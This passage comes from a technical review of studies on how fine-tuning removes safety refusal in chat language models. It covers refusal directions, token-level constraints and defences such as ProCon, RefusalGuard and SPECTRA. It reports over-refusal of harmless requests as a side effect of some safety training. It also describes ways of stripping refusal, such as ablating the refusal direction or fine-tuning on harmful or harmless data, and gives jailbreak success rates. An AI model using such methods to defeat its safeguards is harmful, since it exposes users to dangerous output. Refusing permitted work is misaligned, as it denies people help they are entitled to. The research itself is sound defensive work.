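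They combined this constraint with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The constraint has no effect until the probabilities have moved, so the first steps can do damage without a warm-up. The table gives harmful compliance rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which were 1.5% or lower before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
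|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

On the two harmless datasets, a slower start prevented nearly all of the damage without any constraint. This supports the idea that large early steps cause the damage, but it doesn't show that token position matters. Applying the same β to every token gives better evidence for that. With β at 0.1, fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised compliance to 86.2%. With β at 2, compliance stayed at 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on school maths got only 2.1% of the problems right. Only the uneven constraint preserved both refusal and most of the new skill.

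However, the constraint made fine-tuning on school maths less effective for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Normal fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. A Gemma model kept its full gain under the constraint.

The constraint did worse on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (March 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on school maths with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They compared the early-token constraint with their own method, which protects 50 "safety tokens" wherever they occur in the reply. These are the tokens whose average probability rises most from the base model to the safety-trained one, including "I", "cannot" and "but".

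| Model and measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early tokens limited | Safety tokens limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths accuracy | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths accuracy | 73.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths accuracy | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
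| Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, limiting how much fine-tuning could change the early tokens removed the whole gain in maths, and the model still complied with 80% of harmful requests. Part of the difference from the 2024 results may come from the set-up, which used LoRA and five times as many harmful examples. But later tokens may also matter more in these models, and the constraint barely limits changes to them.

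The safety-token method worked better, but most of the improvement came from changing the reference model's predictions rather than from the choice of tokens. On a news-classification task, Wang and colleagues started with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary and added the parts of their method one at a time. Harmful compliance was 73.0% with the full penalty and 69.0% when the penalty covered only the safety tokens. Giving the most important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the reference model's predictions based on the reply alone. Its predictions are normally based on both the harmful request and the start of the harmful answer, which makes them a poor guide to refusing.

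They also changed the probabilities of the safety tokens directly in the base Qwen2.5-7B model. Making all 50 more likely cut harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, while making random tokens more likely gave 35.0%. The safety tokens can therefore produce refusals, but most of the model's safe replies didn't depend on them, since blocking them raised compliance only to 41.5%.

### Newer training methods and reasoning models

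Most of this evidence comes from chat models that start answering immediately. Newer models often write out their reasoning first, and training can move the decision to refuse away from the opening words.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) does this deliberately. Its model assesses what the user wants, then writes a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE before replying. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision or, in another version, a safe reply. The divergence between the model before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The reply still depends on a short passage before it. Forcing the decision to be REFUSE made every reply safe, even before training, and leaving out the decision line weakened safety more than any other change tested.

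With the decision reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average share of safe replies on five multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. It also refused more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. Ma and colleagues tested safety, general ability and helpfulness, but not whether the new behaviour survives further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples in the same format would presumably change the probability of the word REFUSE sharply, so a forecast for this model should track that word instead of the first few tokens.

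*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against shallowness. It used reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning, safe answers and consistency between the two. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its replies to harmful requests and stayed low on general tasks. However, earlier supervised training had also taught the model a fixed pattern for reasoning about harmful requests, so part of the divergence may reflect that format. A deeper change is also not necessarily durable, since recovery training deepened the change too and harmful fine-tuning still undid it.

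Long reasoning doesn't necessarily delay the decision to refuse or comply either. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The probe used the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself was almost no help in predicting this, and the activations first became strongly predictive near the end of the user's prompt. When Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of the reasoning and generated the final answer several times, the answers rarely switched between refusing and complying.

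These results show when the model settles on refusal, which may not be where safety training changed it most. But they suggest that a score based on visible words could miss a decision already present in the activations. Further safety training mostly made these models more cautious in general. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

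*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) instead places the critical point at the end of the reasoning. In several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end. Both findings can be true if the activations at the start already indicate whether the score will drop late, but neither experiment tests this.

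## The refusal direction and how fine-tuning moves it

Before a model writes a word, its activations can indicate that it will refuse. In many chat models, much of this information lies along a single direction, called the refusal direction. Several groups have measured how fine-tuning changes that direction, and some have tried to protect refusal by keeping it fixed.

### Finding the direction

A researcher gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records its activations at one layer and one token position, usually near the end of the prompt. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

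r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂, and the projection r̂·h measures how far an activation h lies along it. If the average activation is (1, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones, r is (0, 4), r̂ is (0, 1), and the projection is the second coordinate of h.

Almost any two groups of prompts have different average activations, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*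 (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reproduced the effect of removal in a model with 320 billion weights, although the model still refused some violent, sexual and hateful requests.

### More than one direction

In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that a whole cone of directions can control refusal. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) defines such a cone as all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights that are zero or positive. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative.

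The direction also depends on why the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them to the activations had nearly the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

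A shared component can explain this. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5, but if refusal depends only on the first coordinate, adding either one affects refusal equally. The other coordinates might affect the wording. Joad and colleagues split the activations into separate features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to each kind.

Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues had chosen test prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse, so a rate of 50% means no reduction.

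Some training methods are designed to produce several directions that can each cause refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) collected refusal directions at different stages of its safety training and tested them in three finished models. In each model, four to six of the directions, each added on its own, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests.

### The training method shapes the direction

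Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of teaching models to refuse and measured the refusal direction, r, that each one produced. In all three of their models, the directions from plain supervised training and preference optimization resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with written reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the length of r relative to the size of the activations peaked in the middle layers after training without reasoning, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

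The components that most affected refusal also changed. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama, the largest effect after plain training came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block near the end of the network. The comparison with preference optimization is less controlled, because that method used 11,179 examples in a different format, while the supervised runs used 20,000.

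Models with similar refusal directions can differ greatly in safety. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, the directions from plain training and preference optimization had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8. But the plainly trained model complied with 44.2% of a set of adversarial harmful requests, while the preference-optimized model complied with 3.4%.

### Sliding, rotation and relocation

Fine-tuning can change this geometry in three ways, each with its own measure:

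| Change | Measure |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests slide along an unchanged direction | Their average projection on the original r̂ |
| The direction rotates | Cosine between the old r and the new one |
| The direction acts at another layer | The layer where intervening on it changes refusal most |

Suppose a layer has two activation coordinates, and the model refuses when the second is above 2.

| Case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Cosine with old r | Projection of harmful average | Result |
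|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| Sliding | (1, −2.5) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | Complies |
| Rotation | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.8 | 4 | Refuses |

In the sliding case, r keeps its direction and length because the two averages move together, but the model stops refusing. In the rotation case, r turns by 37 degrees without affecting refusal. If refusal relocates from layer 14 to layer 12, the direction may look weak or badly rotated to someone who measures only layer 14, even though the model still refuses.

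Sliding happens in real models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, a probe trained on the original model still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but its original threshold often failed to separate them. Guo and colleagues report that the refusal signal also survives harmless fine-tuning, although a stronger compliance signal overrides it.

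### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured how the refusal direction r rotates during fine-tuning in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca examples, recomputing r at every layer during training. The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. It rotated more in deeper layers of the Llama models and most in the middle layers of Qwen2.

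To test whether this drift causes the loss of refusal, they added a penalty called ProCon to the training loss:

loss = task loss + α × sum of |r̂·h − r̂·h₀|

Here h is the current activation on a token of a training reply, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same token, and the sum covers all tokens and layers. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over six tests, four of which used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

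| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

All the penalised models learned the reasoning task about as well as the ordinary ones. A strong penalty throughout training improved safety further but hurt the task, so Du and colleagues applied it only for about the first four epochs in the Llama models and the first sixteen in Qwen2. Ordinary fine-tuning after that did much less damage to safety than usual. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that a slow start to training prevents much of the damage.

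The penalty also reduced rotation, but it acts on the projection, so it limits sliding directly and rotation only indirectly. Its success therefore doesn't show which of the two had weakened refusal. Like AlignGuard-LoRA, ProCon needs a comparison with an equally strong penalty along random directions, which Du and colleagues don't report.

On Llama-2, adding the safety examples without any penalty cut compliance from 61.2% to 35.3%. Du and colleagues argue that ordinary training data contains only harmless requests, so the penalty does little to constrain activations for harmful ones until safety examples are added. Combining the early penalty with safety examples also reduced compliance when the training data included 100 harmful examples. Compliance was 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.8% with the early penalty alone and 15.2% with both.

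### Protecting a cone

Asif and Amiri measured sliding and rotation separately, using a cone with k basis directions in place of a single vector. For sliding, they projected activations on harmful requests onto the original cone's basis. For rotation, they computed a new cone during training and compared the spaces the two cones span:

drift = 1 − average cosine of the k angles between the two spaces

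With k = 1, this is one minus the absolute value of the ordinary cosine. They also estimated interference, the fraction of the change in an activation that lies inside the original space. If the change is (3, 4) and the space is the first axis, interference is 3/5, or 0.6.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples. As training continued, the projection onto the refusal direction shrank, while drift, interference and compliance with harmful requests grew. Because each quantity rose or fell steadily, their correlation within a run is weak evidence that any one of them causes the others.

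RefusalGuard, their defence, leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small edits to its activations. It penalises the squared length of the part of each edit that lies inside the refusal space. Without the penalty, edits of this kind damaged refusal rapidly, as LoRA did. After training on the ten examples, the results were:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, RefusalGuard | Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | Gemma-2-9B, RefusalGuard |
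|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, three tests | 69% to 75% | 1% to 2% | 68% to 74% | 1% to 3% |
| School maths accuracy | 76% | 67% | 71% | 60% |

The reduction in compliance is larger than ProCon's, but the test is easier in one respect. The ten training examples taught only compliance, so a method that prevented the model from learning anything would also have scored well. The lower maths scores suggest that the penalty also has a drawback. Still, the result fits Nadaf's finding that constraining activations throughout training can prevent misalignment.

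### Adding the original direction back

If fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal without destroying the model's ability to use it, strengthening the signal afterwards should bring refusal back. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried this on five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, edits the weights of one layer so that an output h becomes

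h + α (r̂·Πh) r̂

where r̂ comes from the original chat model, α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. If r̂·Πh is 10 for a harmful request and 0.5 for a harmless one, an α of 0.1 adds 1 and 0.05 along r̂. The edit therefore mostly affects harmful requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Jailbreak success before | After | Compliance with harmful requests in its field before | After |
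|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

Before the edit, four of the five models complied with at most 1% of plain harmful requests, so most of the improvement was on jailbreaks and specialised requests. The fifth, Gemma trained on finance, fell from 21% to zero. Chhabra and colleagues give no figures for the original chat models on these tests, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is restored refusal and how much is new. The share of ordinary Alpaca instructions that the models wrongly refused changed by at most 1.3 points, but few of those instructions resemble harmful requests, so this is a lenient test of over-refusal.

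The experiments also give the best evidence that fine-tuning can move the refusal direction to a different layer or token position. Chhabra and colleagues chose each model's direction by testing candidates from many layers and token positions. After fine-tuning, the best candidate came from a different layer in four of the five models and from a different position in four. Most of the moves were small. In the Llama models, the layer changed from 14 to 13 or 12, which could have happened because several candidates scored almost equally well. In the Gemma model fine-tuned on medicine, however, it changed from 31 to 21.

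To see whether the move mattered, they added different directions at different layers of the medical Llama model, using a simpler version of the edit without Π:

| Direction added | Layer | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| Original model's | New layer | 4% |
| Original model's | Old layer | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's own | New layer | 25% |

The original direction still worked, and it worked best at the new layer. Chhabra and colleagues then measured how much that layer adds along the refusal direction on harmful requests. Fine-tuning had cut this amount by about a quarter, almost entirely because earlier layers passed on a weaker signal, not because the layer's own weights changed. In this model, sliding and relocation seem to explain the damage better than a rotation that made the old direction useless.

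None of this proves that drift caused the loss of refusal, because adding the direction makes chat models refuse more even when they haven't been fine-tuned further, as Arditi and colleagues had already shown.

### Does rotation predict lost refusal?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide a direct test in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, comparing models whose refusal directions rotated by different amounts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Some runs also used 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. In those runs, the models trained on the replies, learned to match the original model's outputs on them, or did both. The table gives averages over three task orders.

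| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful compliance | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, safety replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, original outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
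| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, safety replies | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, original outputs | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone raised harmful compliance to 69.6% and training with safety replies cut it to 1.0%, although both rotated the direction by almost the same amount. A small rotation isn't a reliable sign of safety either, since compliance was 46.7% at a cosine of 0.976 but 7.1% at a cosine of 0.960. Rotation is also a poor way to compare models. Training on the tasks alone rotated Mistral's direction more than Llama's but raised its compliance less, by 17.5 points compared with 32.5.

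So rotation of the refusal direction shows that training has changed how the model represents these requests, but not whether it has made the model safer. A high cosine suggests that behaviour has stayed roughly the same, at least when the training aimed to reproduce the original outputs. That is reassuring only if the original model was safe, and Mistral's original rate was 52.1%.

Fine-tuning can also make refusal independent of the measured direction. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each Llama model's own direction, refusals fell by 71% in the models trained to match the original outputs but by only 6% in those trained on safety replies. The second group may use several directions, or one at another layer. The researchers always measured at the same layer and token position, so they could not have detected a direction that had moved elsewhere.

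### Computing the movement before training

All these studies measured drift in models that had already been trained. For sliding, though, the first-order forecast needs only a suitable behaviour score. Let s be the average projection of harmful requests on the original r̂:

s(θ) = average of r̂·h(x; θ) over harmful requests x

For one step of gradient descent, the predicted change in s is −η ∇s·g, which a developer can compute before training. Its sign distinguishes movement towards the harmless side from movement away from it, which the cosine does not do.

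Rotation is harder to forecast with a gradient. The cosine between the original r and the current one starts at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero, so a first-order forecast always predicts no change. A developer could take one small training step, recompute r and measure the part of its change that is perpendicular to the original. If that part is a fraction q of the original's length and the part along the original stays the same, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + q²). A q of 0.2 gives 0.98, and a q of 1 gives 0.71, about the value for Mistral after training on safety replies. The layer where refusal acts is a whole number, so it has no gradient, and a developer would have to repeat the interventions after a trial run to see whether it changed.

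Even an accurate forecast of how far the projection onto the refusal direction will fall would not give a compliance rate. The medical Llama model lost about a quarter of its refusal signal at the measured layer and still refused all 100 plain harmful requests in one test, although jailbreaks worked on it 31% of the time. To turn a predicted projection into a predicted rate, a developer would need to know how far the projection can fall before the model stops refusing, probably from earlier fine-tuning runs on the same model. The early drift that Du and colleagues saw is also limited evidence for the forecast, which describes a single step, because their first measurement came after a whole epoch of 16,659 examples.

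A developer can also use activations to judge how fragile a model is before choosing the training data. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare a chat model with its base model to find the directions that safety training emphasised most. Their fragility score is higher when harmful and harmless requests are far apart along those directions, especially in late layers, and when the directions differ from the usual refusal direction. They fine-tuned several initially safe models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. The model with the lowest score before fine-tuning complied least with harmful requests after training on the largest set. This result is weak evidence because it rests on one model's rank. The score also ignores the training data, so a developer can't use it to choose the safer of two datasets.

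## How fast harmless fine-tuning removes refusal, and why refusal returns

In the medical Llama model, fine-tuning weakened the refusal signal without removing it, and adding the original direction back made jailbreaks fail much more often. Guo and colleagues looked for the same pattern under more controlled conditions, measuring how little harmless data removes refusal and how little training brings it back.

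### One hundred examples are enough

Guo and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. From each they made two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The four safety-trained versions complied with none of the 330 harmful requests in the test. They then trained all the weights on Alpaca examples for five epochs, which is only 25 gradient steps with 100 examples.

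| Model | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | General knowledge: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat version | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, chat version | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
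| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Refusal had collapsed by 100 examples, and training on 5,000 raised compliance further in only one of the six cases. General knowledge fell by 3 to 16 points after 100 examples and kept falling. This difference between refusal and knowledge is clear in Qwen but weaker than it looks in Llama, because guessing on this four-choice test scores 25%. Of its score above guessing, Llama lost about a third after 100 examples and nearly all after 5,000, so these training settings were harsh.

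Refusal also collapsed when the harmless data came from a dataset other than Alpaca and when the safety training was not supervised. With 100 examples from Dolly, compliance rose to between 64.5% and 79.6%. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference optimization, compliance rose from 0% to 67.0%. The versions that had received extra safety training ended up complying far more than the original chat models, so harmless training did more than undo that extra training.

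### Are a few conflicting examples to blame?

Many researchers have blamed the loss of refusal on "gradient conflict", in which a few harmless-looking examples have gradients that work against refusal. The best evidence for this view is the set of Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected using gradients. If such examples caused all the loss, training on a dataset without them should be safe. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, as measured by a method based on He and colleagues' work and another from Guan and colleagues.

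| Llama version | Random 100 | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues call the damage from random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples comparable, but their figures support a weaker claim. Choosing low-conflict examples reduced compliance by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, and the paper gives no figures for high-conflict examples. The experiment does show that outliers aren't necessary for the damage. Even the random results suggest this, because Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so a random 100 contains, on average, 0.2 of the 100 most conflicting ones.

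This doesn't refute gradient explanations in general, because a ranking only finds the examples with the least conflict, and training on those may still reduce refusal. Nadaf found that first steps on very different texts all moved a misalignment margin the same way, and refusal may behave similarly. The first-order forecast, −η h·g, could test this, but Guo and colleagues don't report it. If it predicts a large fall in refusal for the low-conflict examples too, conflict is widespread. If it predicts no fall, something other than the first gradient must be responsible.

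The ranking may also be weak. As they describe it, the first method scores examples only by their similarity to harmful replies. He and colleagues found this less reliable than also comparing the examples with safe replies.

Other researchers still study individual examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) constructs harmless requests that a model at first refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and examines when training the model to answer them also makes it answer harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores each example by tracking how the weights move towards dangerous directions during training. Such scores can be useful even if outliers aren't necessary for removing refusal, because some examples do more damage than others. But in Guo and colleagues' set-up, filtering out the worst examples would still have left a model that complied with more than half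 of the harmful requests.

### A change in the last layers

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation. A model learns about harmful subjects during pretraining, and safety training teaches it to connect its representation of a harmful request to a refusal. They argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection near the output but leaves the representation unchanged.

Their first evidence comes from curvature. For each weight matrix in Llama, they estimated the Fisher information from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and used its largest eigenvalue to measure the matrix's sharpness. For comparison, they did the same for a model trained on SciQ, a science quiz, using 100 SciQ questions.

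The curvature was more concentrated for refusal than for the quiz, with the largest eigenvalue averaging 49% of the total of the top 64, compared with 27%. Safety training on the 10,000 examples lowered the sharpness by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Training on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last few, by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer's output projection. For the quiz, the sharpness there rose by a factor of 1.2, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

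The rise in sharpness may be a symptom of lost refusal rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues estimated sharpness using fixed refusals from the data the model had trained on. Suppose a refusal is a single token with probability p. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, so a Fisher estimate based on that token is (1 − p)², which rises as p falls. An estimate based on replies sampled from the model would be p(1 − p).

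| Stage | p | Fixed refusal | Sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After safety training | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.0289 | 0.141 |

With the fixed refusal, sharpness falls by a factor of 100 and then rises by a factor of about 12, simply because the model became more confident and then less so. With sampled replies, it falls about fivefold and then rises about threefold. Confidence alone doesn't explain why sharpness in the middle layers changed in the opposite direction, so the pattern across layers is better evidence than the factor of 11.2.

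### The refusal signal survives

The second piece of evidence uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to reply at that point. Guo and colleagues measured a margin at the first token of the reply:

margin = highest logit among refusal words − highest logit among compliance words

In the safety-trained Llama model, the margin became positive near the output. After harmless training, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and higher. By contrast, Asif and Amiri found that training on harmful examples moved the refusal directions. Harmful data may damage refusal more deeply than harmless data, though the two studies also used different measures.

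Guo and colleagues then copied activations between the two models, one layer at a time. Copying the final-layer activation from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in margin, and copying it the other way made the safety-trained model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer causes the switch to compliance. But only a normalization and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its activation is almost the same as copying the output. The copy would restore near 100% of the difference no matter which layer the damage had occurred in.

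Copying the activation restored more at deeper layers, and the most at the end, so later layers contribute to the damage. If the damage were complete by layer 20, copying the activation there would also have restored nearly everything. In the medical Llama model, by contrast, Chhabra and colleagues traced most of the weaker signal at one layer to the layers before it.

### How little it takes to bring refusal back

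Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% in both model families after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, but models given 10,000 safety examples after the longer run lost 11 to 13 points on a yes-or-no reading test. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests, so some of the recovery could be indiscriminate refusal.

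Refusal also came back without any further training. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still has its safety knowledge, because the phrase adds none. This is weak evidence, since base models without safety training also tend to continue a refusal that has been started for them. The difference between the two versions is more interesting. Both received the same phrase and the same harmless training, so the additional safety examples evidently had an effect that survived that training.

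### Why LoRA and flatter training help only at first

If sharpness in the last layers is the problem, training that limits it should protect refusal. Guo and colleagues tried rank-32 LoRA and ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. Sharpness-aware training shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table shows harmful compliance for the versions with 10,000 safety examples.

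| Model and data | All weights | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 examples | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 100 examples | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, 5,000 examples | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

LoRA gave much better protection, but this protection weakened as the data grew. Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection to lower sharpness near the output and the later losses to accumulated drift. They report sharpness only for ordinary fine-tuning, so their explanation of the early protection is untested. LoRA may instead have changed the models less. After 5,000 examples, the Llama version still scored 63.2% on general knowledge with LoRA, and 27.6% when all the weights were trained.

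### Does refusal lie in sharp or flat directions?

Springer and colleagues argue that safety is fragile because it depends on a few directions of high curvature. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the curvature lower. Both can be right. If the eigenvalues fall from (100, 1, 1) to (1, 0.01, 0.01), the curvature is still concentrated in one direction but is 100 times lower. The measurements also differed in several ways:

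| | Springer and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Checkpoints | The chat model | Before and after extra safety training, and after harmless fine-tuning |
| Replies used for the Fisher estimate | 100 safe replies from a public dataset | 100 refusals from the model's own safety training |
| Comparison | Eigenvalues within one model | Largest eigenvalue between checkpoints |

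For a given update, a starting curvature 100 times lower implies 100 times less disturbance, yet 25 steps of harmless training still removed most of the refusals from the version with 10,000 safety examples. Either the updates were too large for a quadratic estimate, or the curvature changed during training. The instability condition doesn't explain the lost refusals either, because the minimum damage it predicts also shrinks in proportion to the starting curvature.

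To decide, someone would have to measure both in the same model, using new harmful requests and replies sampled from that model at each of the 25 steps. If ½ΔθᵀFΔθ at the starting weights matched the measured KL divergence, the starting curvature would be enough for a prediction. If sharpness rose only as refusals disappeared, it would be a symptom of their loss. A separate test would be to put the original last-layer matrices back into the fine-tuned model. If refusal returned, the damage would be in those matrices. Copying activations cannot show this.

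### Two timescales of forgetting

If a behaviour returns after ten examples, fine-tuning presumably suppressed it rather than erased it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long suppression and erasure each take. They used an artificial grammar in which they knew exactly what the model had to represent.

The grammar has 24 symbols. A sequence starts as one symbol, and in each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair, so the final sequence has 16 symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol has six possible rules in each round, and the pairs they produce act as synonyms. Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer on this grammar, deleted three of every six rules, and continued training on sequences generated by the remaining rules. The new data left out the deleted rules without penalising them,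 just as Alpaca leaves out refusals.

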